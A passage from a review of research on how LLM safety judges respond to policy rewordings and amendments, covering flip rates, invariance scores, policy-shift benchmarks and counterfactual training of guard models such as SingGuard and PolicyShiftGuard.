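| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Out of 516 flips, 515 went in the expected direction. The same thing happened under the second base policy and on a third benchmark, ATBench, without a single reverse flip. These judges plainly respond to what the policy says about severity. (Judges do not always pass simpler-looking tests: *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed a grading criterion outright and got the expected reversal in at most about a third of cases.)

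After subtracting jitter, the move from strict to lenient flipped 3 times as many of Gemini's verdicts as the meaning-preserving rewrite that flipped the most. The ratio is about 5 for Claude Haiku, 7 for DeepSeek and 20 for GPT-5.4-mini. These results from the two tables do not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart.

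A narrower version of their claim does hold up: someone who saw only the number of flips could not tell a small real amendment from a reordered paragraph. Going from strict to lenient is a much larger change than most amendments. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" is closer to what a policy team might ordinarily do, and it produced an excess of 4.9 points for Claude Haiku, 6.1 for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and −2.5 for DeepSeek. Each of those is smaller than the same judge's excess when the exceptions merely moved to the front, though the differences are mostly within the margin of error and some of the softened rewrites had not really changed the meaning.

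The direction of flips is also an easy test to pass, because a judge that took "lenient" as an instruction to say "safe" more often, whatever the trajectory, would get a perfect score. The human labels allow a harder test. ASSEBench's annotators had already applied a strict and a lenient standard to the same trajectories, and their labels did not change on the clear ones. If those labels are correct, a judge should change its verdict only on the ambiguous trajectories. The published percentages fit a sample of 150 clear and 50 ambiguous trajectories.

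| Judge | Flips on the 50 ambiguous | Flips on the 150 clear | Flip recall | Flip precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 102 | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35 | 88 | 70% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 45 | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 47 | 34% | 27% |

A judge that flipped verdicts at random would have a flip precision of 25 percent, since a quarter of the sample is ambiguous. Three of the four judges did only slightly better. Their verdicts moved in the right direction, but most of the flips were on trajectories that were not ambiguous.

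This calculation is too harsh on the judges, because ASSEBench's annotators used their own standards rather than these two policies. The strict policy also instructs the judge to default to "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one to lean towards "safe", so the experiment changes the default verdict along with the threshold. A judge that followed both policies faithfully might have good reason to flip its verdict on some clear trajectories. How many is unknown, because nobody has labelled the trajectories under the two policies. Until someone does, the 32 to 71 percent is evidence that judges respond to a threshold, but not that they place it correctly.

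### Version tags and other metadata

Many companies put a version number and a review date at the top of a policy, perhaps to keep track of amendments. In the stress test, notes of this kind flipped 10.5 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, 5.0 percent of DeepSeek's, 3.5 percent of Claude Haiku's and 2.5 percent of Gemini's.

These are raw rates, and jitter explains much of them. Subtracting it leaves 3.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.8 for Claude Haiku, 1.4 for Gemini and nothing for DeepSeek. The direction of the flips is better evidence of a real effect than the size of the rates. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe", and the imbalance is statistically significant for every judge but Gemini. Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges treat version strings as a sign of strictness, which is a reasonable guess. A simple remedy is to keep the version tag in the record of the verdict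 and out of the text that the judge receives.

### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, or PIS:

PIS = max(0, 1 − S × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate pooled over the three meaning-preserving rewrites, with negative values set to zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the expected direction. U is the share of a judge's flips under the meaning-preserving rewrites that the researchers call unreasonable because they occurred on clear trajectories. S is a scaling constant set to 5. A score of 0.8 or more counts as robust, 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, 0.4 to 0.6 as fragile, and anything lower as unreliable.

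| Judge | Unreasonable share U | PIS, base policy | PIS, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

Although E has the largest weight, U decides most of the score. U accounts for nearly 90 percent of the deduction for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and for all of Sol's. This is a problem because U is a share of all flips and does not account for jitter. Three of the five rewrites keep the meaning, and about two thirds of the labelled trajectories that Sol, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek received were clear. If a judge ignored wording completely and flipped only at random, around 40 percent of its flips would therefore count as unreasonable, however rarely it flipped. Sol's U of 31 percent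 is below that level, so it looks like ordinary jitter and does not seem to justify calling Sol "fragile".

The same formula unfairly favors GPT-5.4-mini. Half of its labelled trajectories were ambiguous, compared with a third for Sol, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, so fewer of its flips could count as unreasonable.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how bad each failure is, and they tested 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first among the four small judges in nearly all of them, while the order at the bottom depended on how the researchers treated Gemini's unreadable output. They chose S = 5 so that the worst result would be near zero. Their claim that judges differ "by more than a factor of 20" depends on that choice, because with S = 1 the same results range from 0.81 to 0.94. The components are worth reading, but the single score that combines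 them probably isn't.

The Judge Card, a reporting template, is the better idea. It records the judge model and its version, the audit date, the policy, the sampled items, the temperature and output format, and the number of reruns with the resulting jitter. It also lists each test's results with their error margins, the number of unreadable outputs, and the score. DeepSeek's move from 0.28 to 0.66 under a different policy is a good reason to fill in a new card after each amendment.

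### Wording effects in other studies

Nobody outside the original team appears to have rerun the stress test. The closest independent experiment, Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), found much larger effects. It collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 prompts that share one definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, 13.3 to 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers counted as harmful. Three prompts with the same structure and kind of framing, differing only in phrasing, gave rates up to 20.1 points apart.

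Zhang did not rerun identical prompts to measure how often verdicts flip at random, but such flips go both ways and could hardly raise a rate by 20 points. A bigger problem is that no annotators checked whether the prompts were equivalent. Zhang wrote each one independently, whereas Weng and colleagues changed one clause at a time. A prompt that casts the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" may well imply a stricter standard than the others.

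The effect was also almost entirely confined to copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark. Verdicts on these swung by 39.6 points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. Defining harm as specific, actionable information gives little guidance on how much of a song lyric is too much, so the verdicts depended on the wording. The same thing plausibly happens wherever a policy leaves a question open.

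Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items, with two wordings of each instruction. The judges checked facts, rated summaries, and chose between passages or answers, so none of the tasks involved a safety policy. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks by more than the judges' own noise, and the drop was largest when judges had to give a rating from one to five. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a similar result for renumbering the levels of a rating scale while keeping their definitions. Compared with a repeated run, renumbering did not improve agreement in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it lowered agreement for every judge on at least one benchmark. A platform that flips its severity scale so that 5 becomes the worst level instead of 1 should expect verdicts to change.

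### Amendments labelled "clarification only"

A policy team that labels an amendment "clarification only" is claiming that no settled verdict should change. Whether that is true depends partly on the text, and the six dimensions are a good checklist for reviewing it. For example, adding "Please note that moderators should remove a post when in doubt" changes the default verdict, even though it may read like a clarification.

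Even a revision that clarifies a policy without changing its meaning will flip some verdicts. If DeepSeek's figures held for the archive of 10,000 posts, a harmless rewording would flip about 850 verdicts, 500 from jitter and 350 from the new wording. If the editor also moved the exceptions to the top, the total would be about 1,400. The rates for a real forum are probably lower, because most of its posts are far from violating the policy, while the researchers chose their trajectories to include many unsafe and ambiguous ones. But their policy had six clauses, and real ones run to thousands of words. Weng and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about policies with hundreds of clauses, and it is hard to guess whether moving an exception matters more or less in a document that long.

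Most of the edits that cause trouble are avoidable. An editor who wants to clarify one term can keep the order of the clauses and reorganise them in a separate release, with its own rerun of the old text for comparison. If verdicts on posts that the clarification does not touch then flip more often than they do between runs of the same text, the new wording is the cause, and the team can try another before users notice.

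## Experiments on whether judges apply the new clause or the old one

Most amendments are meant to change some verdicts, although a clarification should leave settled ones alone. Several recent experiments change the rule, keep the content fixed and check whether the verdict changes as the new rule requires. The judges usually respond to some degree, but they miss from about a fifth to more than two thirds of the required changes, depending on the judge and the rule.

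### Deleting a single rule

In the simplest test, Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) took content that broke a rule in a list and deleted only that rule. The content no longer breaks any rule, so a judge that applies the list it receives should switch from "unsafe" to "safe".

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers trained it specifically to apply user-written rules, switched in only 36 percent. With the full list, DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen had similar F1 scores, 56.6 and 55.1 percent, so an ordinary test would not have shown that Qwen switched more than twice as often.

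Li and colleagues suggest that DynaGuard relies on the position of rules and on a general sense of what is harmful, but another of their results casts doubt on the second part. When they deleted the whole list of rules, all three judges passed nearly everything, so DynaGuard does not flag this content without a policy. The remaining rules must be causing it to flag the content. Perhaps it applies a neighbouring rule too broadly, or treats any list of rules as a sign that something is wrong. Some of the content may also have broken a second rule that the labels missed, but that would have affected all the judges, and Qwen with reasoning passed 82 percent of the content.

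A second test kept every rule and changed only the order. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, while that of GuardReasoner-3B, a judge that explains its verdicts, rose from 60.7 to 67.1 percent. Between 66 and 89 percent of verdicts stayed the same across the orderings, depending on the judge, and Qwen with reasoning was the most consistent. The test did not run the same ordering twice, so some of the changes may be random variation between runs. Even so, DynaGuard's 7.5-point drop suggests that inserting a clause in the middle of a policy may affect accuracy by pushing the later clauses down.

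### One image under several policies

Images make a cleaner test because an image can stay identical while the policy changes. PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark that accompanies *PolicyShiftGuard*, has 2,000 test cases built from 265 images. Each image appears with between seven and eight policy prompts on average, and 262 of the images are safe under some prompts and unsafe under others.

Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each of seven risk categories such as nudity, regulated goods and privacy. The image is unsafe if any of the seven policies blocks it. The policies come from contexts such as medical education, journalism, gaming and family-friendly sites, so a medical policy may permit nudity that a family policy blocks. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program applied each policy's rules to those facts. Any difference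 between two labels for the same image therefore comes from the policies.

The Policy Shift Score (PSS) measures whether a judge's verdict changes correctly when the policy does. Cases that share an image and a risk category form a group, and the score uses every pair in the group in which one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. A judge gets a pair right only if both of its verdicts are correct. Suppose two policies block a photograph of a cannabis plant and three allow it, which makes six pairs. A judge that blocks the photograph under one of the two strict policies and allows it under all three lenient ones gets three pairs right and scores 50 percent for that group. The PSS is the average of the group scores.

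The table shows some of the existing models, with figures averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | PSS | Blocked when the policy bans it | Passed when the policy permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 13 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 | 79 | 23 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 | 71 | 34 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 | 53 | 54 |
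| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 30 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 44 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 62 | 87 |

The last two columns, in percent, are calculated from the published scores. If A is accuracy and F is the F1 score, both as fractions, then the violations the judge caught make up F(1 − A) ÷ [2(1 − F)] of all cases. About half the cases in each half of the benchmark are unsafe, since a model that passed nearly everything scored 50.7 percent. The other shares can be calculated from these two. The calculation assumes that accuracy counts only the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

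F1 is a poor measure of whether a judge adapts to a policy change. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its PSS is only 2.4, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4. Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocked almost everything in the first half of the benchmark, which gives an F1 of about 67 on balanced data regardless of the policy. Llama Guard 4 passed nearly everything. A judge that guessed at random would score about 25 on PSS, because it would get both verdicts in a pair right a quarter of the time. The specialised guardrails score far below that because they tend to return the same verdict whichever policy they receive.

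A high score on a conventional benchmark does not show that a judge will apply a revised policy. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B had the highest F1 of the existing judges that the researchers tested on UnsafeBench, which labels images under one fixed policy, but its PSS is only 4.0. Accuracy on PolicyShiftBench does rise with PSS, because the correct label for almost all of that benchmark's images depends on the policy.

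Larger models adapt better, though still not well. Qwen2.5-VL's PSS rises from 4.8 with 7 billion parameters to 27.4 with 72 billion. Reasoning also raised the PSS of Qwen3.5's 35-billion-parameter version from 18.6 to 29.8, but it increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds, which is too slow for most platforms to use on every upload.

### Redefining "unsafe"

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on text. They define steerability as how likely a judge is to change its verdict when the safety policy changes, and susceptibility as how likely it is to do so when other information is added to the prompt, such as worked examples or an explanation of a slang term.

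The researchers tested thirteen judges, ten general models and three trained specifically for safety. The main test set has 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded which of five sensitive categories each item mentioned and how severe the mention was. The base definition counts an item as unsafe only if the severity is high. Because the annotators had recorded category and severity separately, the researchers could work out the correct label under a new definition without collecting new annotations.

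The experiment used two new definitions. The mixed definition makes every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The strict definition makes any mention of any category unsafe, so "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" is a violation. Each judge's final verdict was the majority of five runs.

The new definitions required changes to more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average. Even if every change was correct, their flip recall therefore averaged at most about a third. Accuracy against the new labels fell by up to 15 points.

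The judges in Weng and colleagues' study appeared far more responsive when a whole policy changed from strict to lenient. The two studies are compatible, because that change also altered the default verdict, while applying the new definitions here requires judges to reverse their verdicts on subjects such as self-harm, on which AI developers train their models heavily.

In a control condition, the researchers removed the safety definition, and the judges' accuracy under the base policy stayed within about 2 points of its original level. This may be the study's most worrying finding, because a team that validates its judge on its current policy could get a good result from a judge that doesn't use the policy text, and would find out only when it first amended the policy.

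Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others. A judge that adapted to the mixed definition tended to adapt to the strict one too, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so a team that expects to amend its policy has to measure steerability directly.

### Slower to permit or slower to ban?

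Safety training might make judges cautious, and so slower to permit what the old rule banned than to ban what it allowed. The deletion test is consistent with this, since deleting a rule permits what it banned, and DynaGuard ignored the deletion nearly two thirds of the time.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a larger experiment. Its Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark includes a task called "Adapting to Dynamic Rules", with 2,000 text samples and four sets of rules for imaginary settings, which are comments on a news livestream, chat at an esports event, reviews on a shopping site and discussion on a coding platform. Each set lists a few forbidden combinations of behaviour and target, such as hate based on religion, and permits everything else. The esports rules forbid insults about gender but allow other insults, while the shopping rules forbid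 all insults.

Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that performance dropped sharply on the esports rules. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules. The researchers think the model reacts to offensive words even where the rules permit them.

That may well be true, but the fall in precision doesn't establish it. General insults are the most common behaviour in the samples, so many more samples violate the shopping rules than the esports rules. Precision falls when violations become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 20 percent of permitted comments has a precision of 0.80 when half the comments are violations and 0.50 when a fifth are. The labels may also be unreliable, because three language models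 supplied them and people decided only when all three disagreed. If those models share GPT-4.1's tendency to flag permitted insults, the benchmark will count some of its errors as correct.

The results in PolicyShiftBench suggest the opposite. As calculated in the table, GPT-5.4 passed 91 percent of the cases the policy permitted but blocked only 44 percent of those it banned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also did much better at permitting than at banning, while the specialised GuardReasoner-VL-3B did better at banning. Under the strict definition in the steerability study, every required flip was from safe to unsafe, so every missed flip was a failure to ban.

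The better explanation is that judges tend to stick to the verdict they would have given anyway, whether the amendment tightens or loosens the policy. A general model rarely treats a brand logo or a neutral question about self-harm as harmful, so it is hard to get it to apply a new ban on either. It strongly tends to treat slurs as harmful, so it is also hard to get it to apply an exemption for them. No study has yet measured both directions on matched text, which would require judging the same posts under an old rule and its opposite.

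The direction of an amendment is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs. A platform can learn more by running the judge on the affected posts with no policy at all. If the verdicts already match the new rule, the judge will probably apply the amendment easily. If they match the old rule, the team should expect the judge to keep some verdicts that the amendment was meant to change.

### Habits in the model's weights

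A judge can fail to change its verdict when the new clause requires it for at least three reasons: it learned habits in training that persist in its weights, someone left old examples in the prompt, or both versions of the rule are present at once. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which cause is responsible.

Habit is the best-supported explanation for why judges keep applying the old definition. Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B", and removed all mention of safety. The judges performed as before under the base definition. Under the two new definitions, they changed their verdicts more than twice as often as in the safety version, though still less often than they should have. So the judges understood more of the new definitions than their verdicts in the safety version indicated.

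Part of the improvement may come from a clearer layout. The original prompt states that high-severity content is unsafe and describes high and low severity for each category, so the judge has to take two steps. The neutral prompt states directly which content in each category belongs in A and which in B. A test that changed only the two labels would show how much the word "unsafe" matters.

Another experiment used a deliberately absurd policy, in which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges scored above 95 percent on a set of texts about sports and other subjects. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual prompts, none of which mention sport, so the right answer was always "safe", even for plainly harmful requests. Most judges did well on these too, but Claude models misjudged 15 to 35 percent of them.

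Most judges can ignore the policy they learned when the new one has nothing to do with harm. They have trouble when the new policy differs from the learned one in only a few places, as an amended policy usually does.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about statutes that legislators had amended after the models' training ended. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing on the many questions with two possible answers, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models seldom refused to answer and usually applied the old provision with confidence. A fixed-policy classifier similarly lacks the new text just after an amendment. A policy-conditioned judge has the new text, but its weights may still encode the old rule, and further training is one way to weaken that rule's influence.

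### Old examples left in the prompt

The available evidence suggests that worked examples influence judges less than one would think, though a judge might copy an example decided under the old rule.

Alloula and colleagues gave judges two to four examples with correct labels, then the same number with the labels swapped. On the multilingual prompts, the average F1 score was 0.68 with no examples, 0.71 with correctly labeled ones and 0.69 with mislabeled ones. On a sample from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark in which the judge decides whether a model complied with a harmful request, mislabeled examples lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.57, mostly because of a few of the weaker judges.

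Examples did a little more in the *GMP* experiments. Two examples raised the average F1 across six models by 0.03 on the task with changing rules and by 0.07 on the coding-platform rules, but made almost no difference on a task with fixed categories. Examples may therefore help most when the rules are unfamiliar.

Neither study tested examples that an amendment had made outdated. A model can easily disregard a swapped label because it contradicts both the policy and the model's habits, whereas an outdated example contradicts only the new policy. On the forum that exempted slurs quoted by their targets, for instance, a leftover example that treats a quoted slur as a violation matches the verdict the model would have given anyway, which could make the new clause easier to overlook. Removing or re-deciding old examples takes so little work that a team needn't wait for someone to test this.

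Information in the prompt does affect verdicts when training has not already settled them. The same researchers wrote 194 items around slang and events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06 and the score of Cohere's Command A by 0.19. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on items with rare words. They are therefore likely to apply an amendment about a new drug or insult more readily than one that reverses a familiar rule.

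### Old and new versions side by side

A judge may also receive both versions of a rule, for example when a search tool fetches policy passages from an archive, or when a team pastes in the new clause and leaves the old one further down. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a similar case using the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which keeps an index of which of its technical documents have replaced others.

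The researchers collected 48 cases in which one document had replaced another. The judge saw a question asking which document specified a technology on a given date, an answer that cited the replaced document, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed sentences that announced the replacement. The judge had to say that the cited document was out of date, and other complaints did not count.

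Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and Google's small Gemma 4 model caught 31. When also given a line from a correct amendment record, all four caught 47 or 48, which a simple lookup in the record would also do.

The researchers then deleted half the entries from the record, so that it wrongly showed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

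| Judge | Texts only | Record shows "in force" | Record shows "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, although both documents were in the prompt each time. The judges rarely mentioned any doubt, and they reported no findings in 75 of their 77 misses with the "in force" record. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped very little.

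When warned that the record might be incomplete, the three larger models recovered nearly all the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged 8 of 48 valid documents when given only the texts, and none when also given the record. With the warning it flagged 8 again, so it seems to have stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

The test is small, and its results depend on which entries the researchers removed. In a pilot that removed different entries, Claude lost 1 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, compared with 8 of 17 here. But a second random selection of deleted entries produced a drop for all four judges.

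A platform's equivalent of the amendment record is its change log, or the "in force since" field in its policy database. If that field is wrong or out of date, a judge may apply an old clause even when the new one is also in the prompt. Leaving superseded text out of the prompt is safer than relying on a status line to show which clause is current.

The judges in the study also mistook some updates for replacements. The valid documents they flagged were ones that a newer document had updated but left in force. Given only the texts, each judge made this mistake on 6 to 9 of the 48 updates, always where the two titles were nearly identical. A judge that sees a rule and a separate exemption with a similar heading might likewise conclude that the exemption has repealed the rule.

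Judges had less trouble taking dates into account. When Shah and colleagues set the question at a time before the replacement existed, so that citing the old document was correct, three of the judges raised no false alarms when given only the texts, and Claude raised 3 in 48. This matters for appeals, where the right policy is often the one in force when the user posted. Applying a new rule to an old case is a common enough mistake in law that *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) has a label for it, used when a model applies China's newer Civil Code to a dispute that the earlier Contract Law governs.

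A team can find out which cause explains its missed flips by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the affected posts. It can remove the worked examples, then remove every trace of the old clause, then replace the labels "violating" and "allowed" with neutral ones. If the missing flips appear after one of these edits, and more often than jitter would explain, whatever that edit changed was the cause.

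### Alternative policies and successive versions

Most of these experiments test whether a judge can apply an unfamiliar policy, without revising an existing one. PolicyShiftBench compares a policy for medical education with one for a family site, the Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark compares four imaginary platforms, and the steerability study uses definitions that no platform has adopted. A platform that has revised its rules needs to know whether its judge will stop applying the familiar old ones.

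In *LawShift*, a study of court judgment prediction, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on revised versions of statutes. They divided each article of law into six parts, such as the person it covers, the act, the conditions and the sentence, and defined 31 kinds of revision, such as widening the scope, adding a condition or raising the penalty.

Correct judgments under a newly revised law are often unavailable, so Han and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs relate as expected instead of comparing each with a known correct answer. For example, the outcome should change if a revision removes a condition that the defendant did not meet, and stay the same if the revision concerns something absent from the case. The forum could test its slur exemption the same way, by writing pairs of posts that fall just inside and just outside the clause.

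The models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and struggled when it should change. A model that ignored the revision would show the same pattern, so the first result doesn't show that the models applied the revision. Large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the criminal sentence. All the models did better when the researchers stated the change explicitly than when they expressed it indirectly, which suggests that the models were partly matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes the failures in *LawShift* as a return to outdated legal concepts from the models' training data.

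*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar weakness with a real amendment. It tested chatbots on 60 contract-law cases, ten of which concerned India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 and related developments. ChatGPT got 7 of the ten right, Perplexity 6 and Meta AI 5, while they scored 80 to 100 percent on groups of cases about settled doctrine. Ten cases are too few to rank the chatbots, and the newer cases may be harder. The researchers suspect that older case law dominates the models' answers, but acknowledge that their design cannot confirm this.

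Legal benchmarks generally don't test whether a model applies the right version of a law. *NitiBench+* (2026) surveyed 53 of them and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, 9 record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a model on the version. Content moderation data with labels from before and after a real policy revision is also scarce, though the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu has published some.

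Judges probably have more trouble with successive versions of one policy than with the alternative policies in these experiments. A platform's old rules may have been public for years, so the model could have learned them in training, along with thousands of discussions of how they work. The new version also shares nearly all its text with the old one, so an amended clause on page 30 is easier to overlook than a switch to a medical site's policy. Among the moderation experiments, deleting a single rule from a list is the closest to an ordinary amendment, and even the best judge there missed nearly one in five of the verdicts that should have flipped.

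## Judges trained to accept a revised policy

Several teams have tried to train judges to read whichever policy comes with the item, rather than teaching them a single policy, so that a later edit to the policy changes their verdicts without retraining.

Ordinary safety training can make a judge ignore policy revisions. Most datasets give each item a single label, so the judge can learn to predict the label from the content alone, without using the policy in its prompt. Counterfactual training prevents this by showing the judge the same item several times, each time with a different policy and the label that follows from it. If an item violates half of its policies, a judge that looks only at the item will be wrong about half the time.

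### Four transitions

Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, used this method in *SingGuard* to train a family of judges for text and images. They start with an item already labeled under a default policy and edit a rule relevant to it. The edit may widen the rule, add an exemption, change the evidence or intent that the rule requires, or change its priority over other rules. Then they relabel the item based on the edited text.

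An item's verdicts before and after a policy revision can combine in four ways. If a forum extends its ban on weapon sales to pepper spray and exempts kitchen knives, a post selling a rifle stays unsafe, one selling a kitchen knife goes from unsafe to safe, one selling pepper spray goes from safe to unsafe, and one selling a bicycle stays safe. The unchanged cases are as necessary in the training data as the changed ones, because a judge trained only on verdicts that flip could learn to reverse its usual verdict whenever the policy is unfamiliar.

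The researchers also vary the policy in the prompt. Some prompts contain all the rules, some contain only a few, and others merge several rules into one or give the same rules new titles and numbers. This makes it harder for the judge to rely on a rule's position or name. Language models do most of the labelling and checking, and they make mistakes. On a set that people had labelled, the team's annotation method got more than 90 percent of the safe-or-unsafe labels right.

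The test has 2,000 items, 500 for each transition. Its policy changes are coarser than those in the training data because it adds and removes whole rules and does not edit clauses. SingGuard has a fast mode, which gives a verdict immediately, and a slow mode, which first checks the item against each rule in writing. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Transition | What the test does | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
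|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to unsafe | Replaces the rule that the item broke with another that it breaks | 52.4 | 64.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Unsafe to safe | Removes the rule that the item broke | 73.8 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Safe to unsafe | Adds a rule that the item breaks | 38.0 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Safe to safe | Adds only rules that the item does not break | 94.4 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
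| Average | | 64.7 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

Training helped SingGuard enforce new rules but not stop enforcing removed ones. In slow mode, it was right 66.4 percent of the time when the correct answer was "unsafe", against 45.2 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of comparable size. When the correct answer was "safe", SingGuard was slightly worse, at 81.9 percent against 84.1. SingGuard still missed 43 percent of the newly banned items and flagged 28 percent of the items whose rule had been removed.

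The benefit therefore depends on whether an amendment mostly permits or mostly bans posts. In the archive of 10,000 posts, the amendment permitted 300 posts and banned 100. At the rates in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B would make about 259 of the 400 required flips and SingGuard about 274, a difference that hardly justifies a training run. If the amendment had banned 300 posts and permitted 100, Qwen3-VL-8B would make about 188 and SingGuard about 243.

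Some of the improvement is possible without special training. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model that reasons before it answers, averaged only 3.3 points less than SingGuard's slow mode. The Ant Group team built the test itself, using models to propose and check the rules much as it did for the training data, so the test probably favours SingGuard a little.

### Facts first, rules second

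Working out a new label for every edited rule leaves room for a new mistake each time. The training data in *PolicyShiftGuard* come from the same process as its benchmark, in which vision models record facts about an image and a program applies the policy to those facts. If A(x) is the list of facts about image x and f is the rule in policy p, the label is

z = fₚ(A(x))

where z is 1 if the policy blocks the image and 0 if it passes it.

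For example, the privacy policy for sharing photos on social media blocks an image that shows an identity document, a bank card, or someone's phone number or address. The policy for street-view maps blocks all of those and also clear faces and number plates. Suppose the record for a group photo lists clear faces and none of the other things. The program returns 0 under the photo-sharing policy and 1 under the street-view policy, and nobody has to look at the photo again.

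A platform could relabel its own archive this way after an amendment, as long as the new rule refers only to facts the platform has already recorded. If the rule depends on something else, such as whether the people in a photo agreed to its publication, someone has to check the images again. The recorded facts can also be wrong. The three vision models were unanimous on 97.5 percent of 475,569 decisions, but most of the listed facts are presumably absent from most images, so agreement that high is easy to reach.

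The team trained two judges, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in two stages. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL, the general model that barely adapted to policy changes in the benchmark. In the first stage, which used 3,000 examples, the team shuffled the order of the seven policies in the prompt, their identifiers, and the number that stood for each risk category. The correct answers changed to match, so the judges could not learn that category 03 always means drugs, for example.

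Training with shuffling raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average F1 by 7.2 points compared with the same training without it. But the judge's Policy Shift Score, which counts a pair of policies only if the judge is right under both, fell by 9.7 points on policies it had not trained on. Shuffling stops a judge from memorising the layout of the prompt, but it does not compare the judge's verdicts on one image under two policies. The second stage adds that comparison.

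### The pair loss

The second stage uses 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image and concern the same risk category, but one policy blocks the image and the other passes it. The policies include 14 extra ones that do not appear in any test. Call the prompt with the blocking policy q⁺ and the prompt with the passing policy q⁻. The pair loss is

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(true | q⁺) − s(true | q⁻)])

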